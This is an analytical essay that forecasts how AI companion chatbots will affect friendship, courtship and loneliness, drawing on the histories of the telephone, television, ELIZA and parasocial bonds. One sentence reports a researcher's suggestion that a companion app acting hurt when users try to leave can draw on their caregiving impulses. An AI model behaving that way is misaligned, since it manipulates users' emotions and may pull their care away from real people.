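# Forecasting AI companions' effects on human relationships from earlier technologies

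## What is being forecast, and how past technologies can help

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some users chat with one for a few minutes before bed, while others regard one as a partner. The forecasting question is whether and how much wide use of AI companions will change how people find partners, how they keep friends and how lonely they feel. Direct evidence covers only a few years, because Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, dates from 2017 and ChatGPT from 2022. The telephone, television, the home internet, online dating and social platforms have longer records. They all prompted predictions about people's social lives that we can now compare with what happened.

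### What counts as an AI companion

Dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI openly sell companionship. A Replika user gives the chatbot a name and an avatar, chooses whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner, and can talk to it by voice. Character.AI offers a large selection of characters, many of them created by users, in roles ranging from mentor to lover. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are mainly for tasks and information, but people also confide in them. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week on either Replika or ChatGPT, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some people used Replika for help with their writing, and some treated ChatGPT as a confidant.

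Definitions of AI companions differ. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, limits the term to systems whose makers intend a lasting emotional relationship, which excludes ChatGPT. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term for advice, emotional support and role-play with any chatbot, but evaluates only five apps, all marketed for companionship. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by their relational purpose, because the two increasingly run on the same underlying software. California's SB 243 (2025) defines companion chatbots by capability, as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, technical help or similar work, along with some video-game characters and simple voice-activated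 speakers.

For a forecast about human relationships, it is better to define AI companions by how people use them than by how they are advertised. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce every night may have less to tell a friend. An AI companion is therefore any chatbot used for friendship, support or romance, whether it is a dedicated app or a general assistant. The choice of definition greatly affects any count of users. Among UK adults who had turned to AI for company or support, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a purpose-built companion.

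### Loneliness and social isolation

The World Health Organization, in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections people want and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections. Someone can be lonely despite having a spouse and a busy office, or content while living alone.

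Loneliness and social isolation overlap less than one might expect. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, compared them in 2,182 older Americans, using marital status, living arrangements, volunteering and other rough signs of isolation. Each sign was associated with loneliness in the expected direction, but none accounted for more than 5% of the variation in it. So a chatbot could reduce loneliness without reducing isolation. A widower who talks to Replika every evening might report less loneliness while seeing no more people than before. Whether that is a good outcome depends partly on values, but forecasters should state whether they are predicting loneliness or isolation.

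Psychologists measure loneliness by questionnaire, most often with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The revised version from 1980 has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There is no one I can turn to". People answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, such as "I feel part of a group of friends", then add up all the scores for a total between 20 and 80. That version was too long for a telephone interview, so Hughes and colleagues cut it to three questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. The answers (hardly ever, some of the time, often) score 1 to 3, for a total between 3 and 9.

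*Measuring loneliness* (2018), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, recommends asking those three questions plus a direct one, "How often do you feel lonely?" The indirect questions are useful because some people, perhaps especially older men, are reluctant to admit to loneliness. The direct one lets people judge for themselves.

These scales are better at comparing people than at tracking changes over time. Alma Economics (2025), in *Research on the measurement of loneliness*, reviewed 50 studies of programmes that tried to change people's loneliness and found no evidence on which scale detects change best. People who run such programmes had already complained that the short British measure was not sensitive enough. So when a trial using a three-question scale finds no effect, the scale may have missed a real change.

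AI companions also make loneliness scores harder to interpret. The UCLA Loneliness Scale includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it". A devoted Replika user could agree with that and mean the app. Their loneliness score would fall, but nobody could tell from the total whether their human relationships had improved.

Researchers can measure isolation by counting the time people spend with others or the number of confidants they have. In a time diary, people record what they did the previous day, for how long and with whom, which gives minutes of company per day. To count confidants, interviewers ask people to name those with whom they have recently discussed important matters. The two measures can give different results. Losing one of two confidants is a serious loss, but it might barely show in a diary full of meetings and family meals.

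### Displacement, complements and who is at the other end

Displacement occurs when people give a technology time or confidences that they would otherwise have given to other people. For example, a woman who used to ring her sister after bad days at work might now tell ChatGPT instead. If she asks ChatGPT how to apologise to her sister and then rings her, the chatbot is a complement, meaning that it increases or supports contact with people.

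Under that definition, an hour on Character.AI that replaces an hour of television doesn't displace time with people, so total hours of use are a poor guide to harm. Displacement can also involve care as well as time. De Freitas suggests that an app that acts hurt when the user tries to leave can draw on the user's wish to look after someone, and that this care may be diverted from people.

Technologies also differ in who is at the other end. The telephone is a channel that connects one person to another, while television is a substitute that supplies company with no other person taking part. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, similarly separate AI that acts as a communicator from AI that only mediates. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because an AI communicator both carries the message and produces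 it, as *Communicating through or communicating with* points out. For relationships, the practical test is whether another person takes part, and with an AI companion nobody does.

Channels, which connect people, and substitutes, which take the place of another person's company, can both displace other contact between people or complement it. A phone call can replace a visit, and a television series can give colleagues something to talk about over lunch. But a friend who gets a call instead of a visit still has some contact with the caller, which is lost when a chatbot replaces the visit.

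### Forecasting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting, also called the outside view, starts from how similar past cases (the reference class) turned out, then adjusts for any differences in the new case. LessWrong's *Outside view* gives the example of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. Their record with earlier essays would probably have been a better guide than their plans. *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces the method to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on decisions under uncertainty, and recommends it to planners of large projects.

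Those planners have an easier job because they can look up what many finished projects cost. A forecaster of AI companions has only a handful of technologies to compare, and scholars still argue over what some of them did. Even for construction projects, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, see open questions about the method's validity and limits. With so few cases, the method cannot produce a trustworthy probability, but it can put a burden of proof on dramatic forecasts. Anyone who expects AI companions to halve the number of friendships should be able to point to an earlier technology that had a comparable effect, or explain why this one will be the first.

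The forecast depends largely on what we compare AI companions with. A comparison with the telephone suggests that people will use them for social purposes, while a comparison with television raises the worry that people will spend their evenings at home. De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people, which suggests another comparison, with pets, that rarely comes up in this debate. Few people worry that dogs are ending friendship, yet like AI companions, dogs respond to their owners, are available on demand and seldom criticise.

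In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman called Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford the expert on how to choose a reference class. He guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise picking more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. For AI companions, they probably will. One sensible response is to choose a class for each outcome, since online dating is an obvious precedent for courtship but a poor one for the loneliness of an 80-year-old. The final adjustment for how AI companions differ from earlier technologies also needs care, because it gives the forecaster's hunches another chance to influence the result. AI companions do differ from television in that they talk back, but the size of the adjustment should depend on evidence, and the forecaster's sense that the technology is unprecedented is weak evidence.

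### What each kind of study can show

The simplest design is the survey correlation. Researchers question many people once and check whether, say, heavy users are lonelier than light users. If they are, the technology may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have drawn them to it. A divorce or a move to a new city could also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

A panel study surveys the same people more than once. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Repeated surveys let researchers check whether heavier users got worse from where they started. They don't rule out the effect of other changes in people's lives, and the people who drop out (nearly two thirds here) may differ from those who stay. Zhang and colleagues also measured time with other people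 at the second survey and compared it with chatbot use at that same survey, so that part of the analysis can't show which came first.

A randomized trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups should start out alike, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Comparing the warm and cold versions shows the effect of warmth, but not whether either version is better than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues came closer to answering that question with a separate trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and were then left alone for a month. Trials also tend to be short, and they usually treat people who don't know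 each other, so they miss what happens to a group of friends when half of them take up the same habit.

Rollout studies can detect such effects because they compare whole communities, including the people who never buy the technology. They compare places or groups that received a technology earlier with those that received it later, as when television signals reached some towns years before others. The results can mislead if the order of the rollout depended on something else that affects relationships. If richer towns got television first, for example, the effect of wealth gets mixed up with the effect of television. This design is hard to use for AI companions because app stores make them available in nearly every town on the same day.

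In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit existing users and randomly assign some of them to stop for a time, often for payment. This has a clear advantage over giving an app to people who never wanted it, because the habits being studied are real. But giving up a social platform for a month while friends stay on it is different from living in a world without the platform. The first weeks may also be unrepresentative, since people need time to find something else to do.

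### What an effect of 0.1 SD means

Since studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. For a trial the sum is simple:

effect in SD = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD

The older Americans surveyed by Hughes and colleagues averaged 3.89 on the three-item scale, with an SD of 1.34. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore about 0.13 points on a scale from 3 to 9. The average would shift by that much if 13 people in 100 changed one answer by one step, say from "some of the time" to "hardly ever", and the other 87 changed nothing. On the 20-item scale, *The Effect of Loneliness on Social Networking Sites Use* reports an SD of 10.8 for university students in Shiraz, Iran, so 0.1 SD is about one point out of a possible 60.

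No individual would notice a 0.1 SD increase in loneliness. If a technology raised a group's average loneliness by that much and scores followed a bell curve, a random person from that group would be lonelier than a random person from a group without the technology about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the technology had no effect.

Across a population, a small shift in the average can matter more because it moves many people over a threshold. The WHO estimates that loneliness affects 1 person in 6. If everyone's score rose by 0.1 SD, again assuming a bell curve, the share above the threshold for loneliness would rise from about 17% to about 19%. In a country of 50 million, about 1.3 million more people would be lonely. This is only a rough guide, because real loneliness scores bunch at the low end. The average would also rise by 0.1 SD if nine people in ten felt no change and the tenth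 became lonelier by a full SD.

In surveys and panels, by contrast, a figure of 0.1 usually means that people who are one SD apart in their *use* of a technology are 0.1 SD apart in loneliness. This compares heavier and lighter users, and it can't be read as the effect of taking up the technology.

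## The telephone: fears for visiting and home life, and what people did with it

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in March 1876, and 50 years later Americans were still arguing about its effect on family life and friendship. Although the telephone connects people to each other, many feared that it would end visiting, expose private life and let suitors bypass parents. Visiting seems to have survived and may even have increased. But researchers had no loneliness scale in 1910, so we can rule out a collapse in social life much more confidently than a small decline.

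### What people feared and hoped

In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, discussed whether the telephone made men lazy and whether it would "break up home life and the old practice of visiting friends". Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) quotes their questions. The Knights were asking rather than predicting, though after 50 years of telephones they could in principle have looked for evidence. In 1929 an American professor made nearly the opposite complaint, that telephones and cars let neighbours interrupt one's leisure whenever they liked.

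Earlier critics worried about exposure. A London writer predicted in 1897 that people would soon be "transparent heaps of jelly" to each other. Two years later a British newspaper complained that the telephone left little room for reflection and caused a feverishness that was bad for domestic happiness. It's hard to say what evidence would settle the 1897 prediction or many of the other early fears.

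Other fears concerned young women. A writer in the trade magazine *Electrical World* joked that a suitor could now play his guitar into the transmitter without worrying about shotguns or bulldogs. In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), the historian Carolyn Marvin takes such stories seriously because she thinks they show what people were really arguing about. The Frailest Thing's *New Media and the Recurring Crisis of Norms* (2019) quotes her view that the early history of electric media was about "who is inside and outside, who may speak, who may not". A man who telephoned could reach the daughter of the house without first getting past someone at the front door who could look him over. Marvin told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone changed people's ideas of social trust, since they could no longer judge a stranger by face and manner.

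Marvin's account explains why the fears arose, but a joke about a guitar isn't evidence that any couple courted that way. Some of the worries faded as customs changed. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White called a dinner invitation by telephone inexcusable except between very intimate friends. By the 1920s Emily Post, another etiquette writer, had accepted telephone invitations to dinner.

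The hopes were at least as great as the fears. In 1907 John J. Carty, chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, predicted a world telephone system that would require a common language and join everyone on earth "into one brotherhood". *Telephones on Farms*, a 1902 newspaper article, credited the telephone with easing the isolation that drove young men from the farm to the town, and said a movement back to the land had already begun. According to Rayman, a journalist who collected such forecasts, the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley expected the telephone to weaken local ties in favour of national ones. Two world wars followed Carty's prediction, and Americans kept leaving the countryside. Cooley's forecast is more useful because later research could test it.

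### A business tool that people used for company

The companies that sold telephones spent decades misjudging what people wanted them for. The sociologist Claude Fischer, in *Gardez le contact!* (1990), attributes the mistake to promoters seeing the telephone as a direct descendant of the telegraph and assuming that people would also use it for practical messages. Doctors and drugstores bought telephones to handle orders, and business owners put them in their homes so that colleagues could reach them quickly. Some owners forbade their wives to tie up the line.

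In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed how people were using the service and classed 30% of all calls as "idle gossip", at an average of 7.5 minutes each. Gossip probably took up much more than 30% of the time on the line. If the other calls averaged 2.5 minutes, for example, the sum would be:

(0.3 × 7.5) ÷ (0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 2.5) = 56%

Telephone companies that charged a flat rate for local calls earned nothing extra when customers talked more. Two companies, one in Indiana and one in Oregon, asked state regulators for permission to charge for each call. Many subscribers attended the Indiana hearing, and many testified that they didn't mind women talking for as long as they liked. Regulators in both states refused the requests, though Oregon's denounced gossiping.

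Telephone companies eventually realized that they could make money from sociable calls. A California firm advertised in 1911 that the farmer's wife "cannot be lonesome with the Bell Service". A 1921 Bell advertisement described a family's regular Thursday-night call to distant relatives, and a 1931 company sales manual recommended telephoning friends between visits to maintain intimacy. Reed (2000), reviewing Fischer's book *America Calling*, dates the general change of strategy to the 1920s. Managers had noticed that Americans were buying cars instead of telephones.

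Fischer credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper on the years 1880 to 1920, gives the companies a larger role. Through advertisements, instructions and corrections from operators, they taught people to answer promptly, speak clearly and follow a script. Many users ignored the rules, but by the 1920s the training had largely worked. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company can teach people to answer promptly without deciding whom they talk to or what about. The 1909 survey supports Fischer on whom people talked to and what about, since customers were gossiping while the industry still disapproved. After the companies began to advertise friendship, their influence is much harder to separate from what people wanted anyway. ChatGPT has a similar history so far, since it was offered as a product for tasks and many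 people have turned to it for company.

### How many homes had a telephone

The telephone spread slowly by recent standards. The United States had over a million telephones in 1900, and by 1930 almost 41% of homes had one, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. The Depression then reversed the trend, and by 1933 more than 2.5 million households had cancelled their service, leaving fewer than a third of homes with a telephone. *1930s Madison, Wisconsin, Column-Graphed (2013)* gives 31% for 1932 and 35% for 1940, while other estimates for 1940 go as low as 32%. Both 1940 figures are below the 1930 share. The share passed 90% only much later and was 93% in 1980, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003).

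Farms gave up their telephones earlier and in greater proportion. According to US Department of Agriculture farm census tables, 38.7% of farms had a telephone in 1920, 34.0% in 1930 and 25.0% in 1940. The number of farms with telephones fell from about 2.5 million to 1.5 million over those two decades, and the decline began well before the Depression. In 1950 the share was still slightly below its 1920 level. *Technology's Retreat* (Fischer, 1987) is devoted to this decline, which counts against the ideas that a communication technology can only spread and that the most isolated people will keep it longest.

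The telephone cancellations of the early 1930s look a little like a huge deactivation experiment. Researchers could have asked whether families who lost the telephone saw less of their friends or felt lonelier. But many of those families had also lost jobs, savings or a farm, and any of those losses could affect friendships. Without a comparison group in similar trouble, even a good survey would have been hard to interpret.

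### What Fischer found

Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) is the main study of how the telephone affected American social life up to 1940. *Claude Fischer's America Calling (2013)*, a summary by one of the book's readers, describes five linked pieces of research. Fischer and a team of assistants examined how the industry marketed telephones to households, especially rural and working-class ones, and analysed where in the country people subscribed. They wrote social histories of three towns in the San Francisco Bay area (Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael). In those towns, they tested how a household's occupation, number of adult women and distance from the centre related to whether it had a telephone. They also interviewed 35 elderly residents about their memories of the telephone. Their written sources included telephone company records, census and voter records, advertisements and local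 newspapers.

Fischer concluded roughly the opposite of what the Knights of Columbus had feared about visiting. The telephone made events easier to arrange, so people held more of them and met in person more often. In this forecast's terms, it was mostly a complement to meeting in person. A woman organising a church supper could speak to ten helpers in an hour, when previously she might have spent the afternoon walking from house to house. She had fewer conversations on doorsteps, but suppers like hers were more likely to happen.

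Fischer also found that people mainly called those they already knew. The telephone seems to have strengthened small local circles, whereas promoters had expected it to link strangers across great distances and Cooley had expected local ties to suffer. Evidence collected much later in France is consistent with this. Rivière, in *Le téléphone*, compared people's telephone contacts with those they saw face to face. The telephone network was smaller and less varied than the face-to-face one, with a core of intimates. It was also less spread out than Rivière had expected, with half of the people in it living within ten kilometres. Rivière had data on individuals, which Fischer mostly lacked, but the data came from a country long used to the telephone.

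Women did most of the sociable calling. Michèle Martin, who wrote the early telephone history *Hello, Central?*, told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone was in some ways liberating for women who spent their days at home. They had much more contact with other people and did not have to dress for a visit each time. Fischer calls the telephone and the car "technologies of sociability" in a passage quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012). Sellers had marketed both for other purposes, but women in particular used them to socialize. Fischer describes books and television, however, as "asocial stories".

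The telephone's effect on rural loneliness is harder to assess. Fischer, in *The Myth of the Loneliness Epidemic*, argues that most alarms about loneliness since the early 1900s have reflected rising expectations more than real isolation. He makes an exception for farm women, whose isolation he thinks justified worry. A telephone could plausibly have helped a woman whose nearest neighbour lived two miles away, and the 1902 article states confidently that it did. But that article is enthusiasm, the 1911 advertisement is marketing, and Fischer's 35 interviewees lived in towns. The later fall in farm telephones doesn't show that they were useless against loneliness either, because a family short of money may give up something it values.

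Fischer concluded that the telephone did not radically alter American life. Rayman quotes him as writing that "Americans used it to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life".

### What Fischer's data could not detect

Subscriber records show which households had a telephone, but not how often their members visited friends before and after it arrived. Memories can fill part of the gap, but Fischer's interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier. They also all still lived in the three towns, so his team could not hear from anyone who had moved away and kept up with old friends by telephone. This could have made telephone use look more local than it was. Reed, who admired the book, also questioned the sampling, because Fischer had used certain documents selectively.

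Small effects were out of reach. Suppose that someone had found good records of visiting for 35 households, about half of them with a telephone. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), the smallest difference that such a comparison could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(1/17 + 1/18) ≈ 0.95 SD

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take about 3,100 households. Fischer didn't use his interviews in this way, and he had much larger samples for questions about who subscribed. But his evidence on visiting and loneliness, which matter most here, fell well short of that number. The elderly residents he interviewed would surely have remembered if their parents' friends had stopped coming to the house, but they could easily have missed a fall of one visit in twenty.

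Cars make the problem worse because they spread over the same years and made visiting easier. If the telephone reduced visits slightly while cars increased them a lot, Fischer would have seen visiting go up. The kind of visit may also have changed. Elon University's history of the telephone describes calls replacing unexpected visits from relatives and neighbours as a gain for privacy. People who enjoyed those visits might have called it a loss. A count of total visits would not show this change, because it treats a planned supper and an unannounced chat on the porch alike.

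The telephone may also have affected people who didn't have one, who were the majority throughout the period. If friends with telephones started using them to arrange their evenings, those without may have heard about fewer of these plans. Fischer deliberately studied the telephone from the consumer's side, an approach better suited to learning what subscribers did with it than what happened to everyone else.

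Mid-twentieth-century surveys had more data on individuals. Smithsonian magazine reports that they found no sign that the telephone had eroded social contact, and some found that people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. These findings are only partly reassuring, because people with many friends have more reason to get a telephone and more letters to write. Telephone owners could therefore write more letters than other people even if the telephone slightly reduced everyone's letter-writing.

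Part of the disagreement about Fischer's conclusion is over words. *Claude Fischer's America Calling* says it is strange to conclude that the telephone left American culture largely unchanged when, on Fischer's own evidence, it sped up social life and drew local circles closer. The objection seems fair. "Reinforced existing ways of life" can describe almost any result short of a revolution, so it is a poor forecast unless someone says in advance what would contradict it. The narrower claim, that people would mostly call those they already knew, could have turned out false. Online dating later tested it harder, because its purpose is to introduce strangers.

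### Courtship by telephone

The evidence on courtship is very thin. According to American Heritage's review of Beth Bailey's *From Front Porch to Back Seat*, a man in the nineteenth-century American middle and upper classes asked permission to call on a woman at home, and she and her family decided largely on the basis of his background and breeding. In the twentieth century, going out on dates replaced these visits. A telephone would have made dates easier to arrange, but cars and cinemas arrived in the same decades, and either could have drawn couples out of the parlour without it.

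The telephone may also have given couples less privacy than the joke in *Electrical World* implied. A family with one telephone could overhear one side of every call. Many early subscribers also shared a party line with other households, and neighbours often listened in.

Most of what survives about the telephone and courtship is imagined. The University of Ottawa's *Brief Historical Context of the Telephone in the 1940s to 60s*, an online exhibit, mentions nineteenth-century fantasies of romance by telephone but offers no evidence about actual couples. None of Fischer's five studies was about courtship. To find out whether the telephone changed it, researchers would need to compare how couples met and whom people married in households with and without a telephone, allowing for income and cars. The telephone's history can therefore inform forecasts about visiting and friendship, but it should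 carry almost no weight in a forecast about how people find partners.

### Who forecast the telephone well

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early predictions about the telephone with what happened. Many of these predictions are listed by Elon University, including that the telephone would further democracy, take business from the post office, help both criminals and the police, bring world peace and reduce loneliness. With so many predictions, some were bound to come true, so counting the successes proves little. Pool wanted to know who had been right and how.

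He gave most credit to people who combined technical knowledge with market analysis, including Bell, his backer Gardiner Hubbard and Theodore Vail, who later ran AT&T. In 1878, when most telephones simply joined two points, Bell described to investors a central office with wires branching out to homes, shops and factories. Anyone with a plan like that has to work out who will pay, how much, and what customers would otherwise use, which keeps the forecast realistic. Bell and his colleagues also had an advantage over other forecasters because they could build what they predicted.

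Some of the failed forecasts also came from people who thought about the market. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, argued in 1878 that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His comparison was reasonable for sending messages, but an errand boy could not let someone chat with a sister across town for seven and a half minutes. Preece considered only the messages people were already sending, and did not foresee the conversations they would have once talking at a distance was easy.

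The telephone industry made much the same mistake for decades, which suggests a limit to Pool's finding. Technical and commercial knowledge helped people foresee how the network would grow, but it was not much help in predicting what friends and families would do with it. In 1891, for example, Carty correctly raised the possibility of telephones without wires. His prediction of world brotherhood failed, and his engineering knowledge had given him no reason to make it.

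Pool also observed that the telephone often had opposite effects. It helped some businesses put offices in skyscrapers and others leave the city centre. The telephone may also have both brought friends together and kept them apart, if people arranged more suppers but dropped in on each other less.

President Hoover had a commission study social trends, and in 1933 two of its contributors, Malcolm Willey and Stuart Rice, concluded that neighbours were simply using the telephone for the chats they used to have over the back fence, according to Rayman. This was one of the better judgements, and it is close to what Fischer concluded about local ties almost 60 years later. But it was hardly a forecast, since Americans had by then been talking to their neighbours by telephone for half a century.

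## Television and early artificial companions: company with no one at the other end

Television is a closer precedent for AI companions than the telephone is, because it substitutes for other people's company, while the telephone connects people to each other. Someone who spends an evening with a favourite sitcom family may feel they have had company. From the 1960s, computer programs, toys and robots offered similar company by imitating conversation and affection.

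### One-sided relationships

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this kind of company in a 1956 article, *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*. Television hosts looked into the camera and chatted as if to a friend, and viewers came to feel they knew the hosts. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a performer or character who does not know the person. *Harvesting easter eggs* distinguishes this relationship, which persists after the programme ends, from a parasocial interaction, which is a single episode of feeling addressed.

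One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose host spoke to each listener as though he were her sweetheart. Thousands of men wrote to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl thought parasocial bonds usually complemented a normal social life and became pathological only when they replaced one. If they were right, television should have done little to reduce most people's social contact and harmed mainly those who were already isolated.

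Parasocial relationships are common. In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) screened 1,087 British and American adults and found that 52% had a strong one with a YouTuber, a celebrity or a fictional character.

AI companions stretch the definition of parasocial interaction because they answer the user. *Loneliness to consumption intention* (2026) treats companion apps as an extension of it, in which personal, real-time replies may make the bond feel mutual. Television is a weaker form of company, so evidence about it could understate both the comfort a chatbot gives and the time it takes away from other people.

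### Favourite programmes as a relief for loneliness

The best-known evidence that television can ease loneliness is *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009), which reports four studies. In the first, 701 students reported that they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching them. Watching whatever happened to be on helped less, according to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2009). This suggests that the characters mattered as well as the distraction, though students might also credit a favourite programme with any pleasant feeling.

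The other three studies were experiments in which people wrote about television instead of watching it:

- In the second, 102 students wrote about programmes, some of them after recalling a conflict with someone close. Those who had recalled a conflict wrote for longer about a favourite programme, but not about other television.
- In the third, with 116 people, recalling a conflict lowered self-esteem among those who then wrote about ordinary viewing. Those who wrote about a favourite programme showed no such drop.
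- In the fourth, 222 people wrote for ten minutes about a favourite programme, ordinary viewing or an academic success. Thoughts of rejection came less readily to those who had written about the favourite.

The experiments measured relief only minutes after the writing, so they can't show whether it lasted. The last one also measured thoughts of rejection, which are not the same as loneliness. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) reports that the researchers did not know whether favourite programmes satisfy the need to belong or only suppress it. Either could give someone less reason to ring a friend that evening, but if television only suppresses the need, the loneliness should come back.

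Later evidence is mixed. A dissertation chapter, *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, adapted the third experiment to video games. After writing about being rejected, 359 players wrote either about a game with a story and characters or about one without, such as Tetris. The two groups' feelings of belonging barely differed, at 6.37 and 6.27 respectively, a gap of 0.05 SD. This is only weak evidence against the idea that game characters can restore belonging, because players who wrote about games without characters felt as much belonging at the end as they had at the start. Either the rejection task had not worked or its effect had worn off, so there was little lost belonging to restore.

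*Hidden addiction*, a review of research on heavy viewing, reports that people relax quickly in front of the television but feel less relaxed just after they switch it off. It also reports that lonely people watch more, which could be because television comforts them, because it makes people lonely, or both. De Freitas notes that earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found no conclusive evidence that technologies before AI companions reliably reduced loneliness. Television seems able to provide brief relief, but the evidence for longer relief is weak.

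### Television and the decline of group life

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the most influential case that television displaced social life. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), he documented a long fall in Americans' participation in clubs, civic organisations and other groups. The title refers to his finding that far fewer Americans were bowling in leagues, even though more were bowling overall. Putnam guessed that electronic entertainment, mainly television, explained perhaps a quarter of the decline in participation. Heavy viewers did take less part in civic life, but this may be partly because people with nowhere to go in the evening watch more television.

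Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that Putnam relied on a single study for evidence of cause and effect. The study compared three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. One had no television until 1973, and its residents participated less in community activities after it arrived. But with only three towns, a local event in any one of them could have distorted the comparison.

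Benjamin Olken, an economist, found a much better test in rural Indonesia. Mountains block television signals, so some villages in East and Central Java could receive more channels than others nearby. Once he excluded two extreme areas, reception had no clear relation to what the villages were like in 1990, before private television reached them. Olken compared about 600 villages with others in the same district, using surveys from 2003 and 2004. The table shows the estimated effect of each extra channel.

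| Measure | Change for each extra channel |
|---|---|
| Time spent on television and radio | 14 more minutes a day |
| Number of social groups in the village | 7% fewer |
| Attendance at group meetings per adult, as local leaders reported it | 11% lower |
| Types of group that each adult took part in over three months | 4% fewer |
| Meetings that each adult reported attending | 4% fewer, but not statistically significant |
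| Adults who said that people in general can be trusted | 4 percentage points fewer, from an average of 25% |

Attendance fell by about 0.1 of the standard deviation across villages. It fell for neighbourhood associations, school committees and informal savings clubs, but showed no clear decline for religious groups. Richer people cut their attendance most.

Olken checked the result with national surveys from before and after private television arrived. Each extra channel lowered the share of people who had taken part in any of six kinds of organisation by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When Olken used only the differences in reception that mountains caused, the estimate rose to 8 points. However, a cruder measure of reception showed no effect on viewing or the number of organisations in the Java villages. Olken suspects that this measure, which recorded only whether a signal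 arrived and not whether it was watchable, missed the differences that affect viewing.

Most of the extra viewing time did not come from meetings. Fourteen minutes a day is 21 hours over three months, while the villagers' own reports imply about one meeting fewer in that period. If a meeting took two hours, the sum is:

2 ÷ 21 ≈ 10%

The other 90% must have come from something else, such as sleep, chores, idle time or visits, and people probably listened to some of the radio while they worked. The figure is rough because the estimate for meetings is uncertain. Time may not be the whole explanation, since the fall in trust suggests that what people watched or heard also changed their attitudes.

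Horton and Wohl's view does not fit these results well. The losses affected ordinary villagers in ordinary groups, and richer households were not obvious candidates for isolation. When a savings club closes, its members lose it whether or not they own a television. Olken also found signs that people visited each other less, especially when one of the households had no television, though the drop was not statistically significant in every test. One explanation he offers is that television owners increasingly preferred to stay at home.

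Olken's surveys did not measure loneliness, the number of confidants or the closeness of friendships. A villager who skipped the neighbourhood association might have kept every close friend. The study estimates the effect of having more to watch, rather than the effect of television's arrival, because 70% of households already owned a set and people watched for about two hours a day.

### ELIZA, Tamagotchi and companion robots

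In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that conversed by typed text. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword and used a fixed rule to build a reply, without understanding what the user had typed. A remark about the user's mother could bring a request to hear more about the family. If ELIZA found no keyword, it might ask the user to go on.

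People confided in Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That is a strong conclusion to draw from anecdotes, and wanting privacy doesn't prove that the secretary was deluded. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues were more hopeful in 1966, when they suggested that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. No system did so for decades. Weizenbaum and Colby were both right that people would confide in a machine, but they could not learn from ELIZA what years of doing so would lead to, since hardly anyone had a reason to keep talking to it for that long.

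A 2008 study by Nicholas Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more inclined to see objects as humanlike. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues repeated part of that work in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (2024) and could not confirm the link. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that AI companions will appeal only to the lonely.

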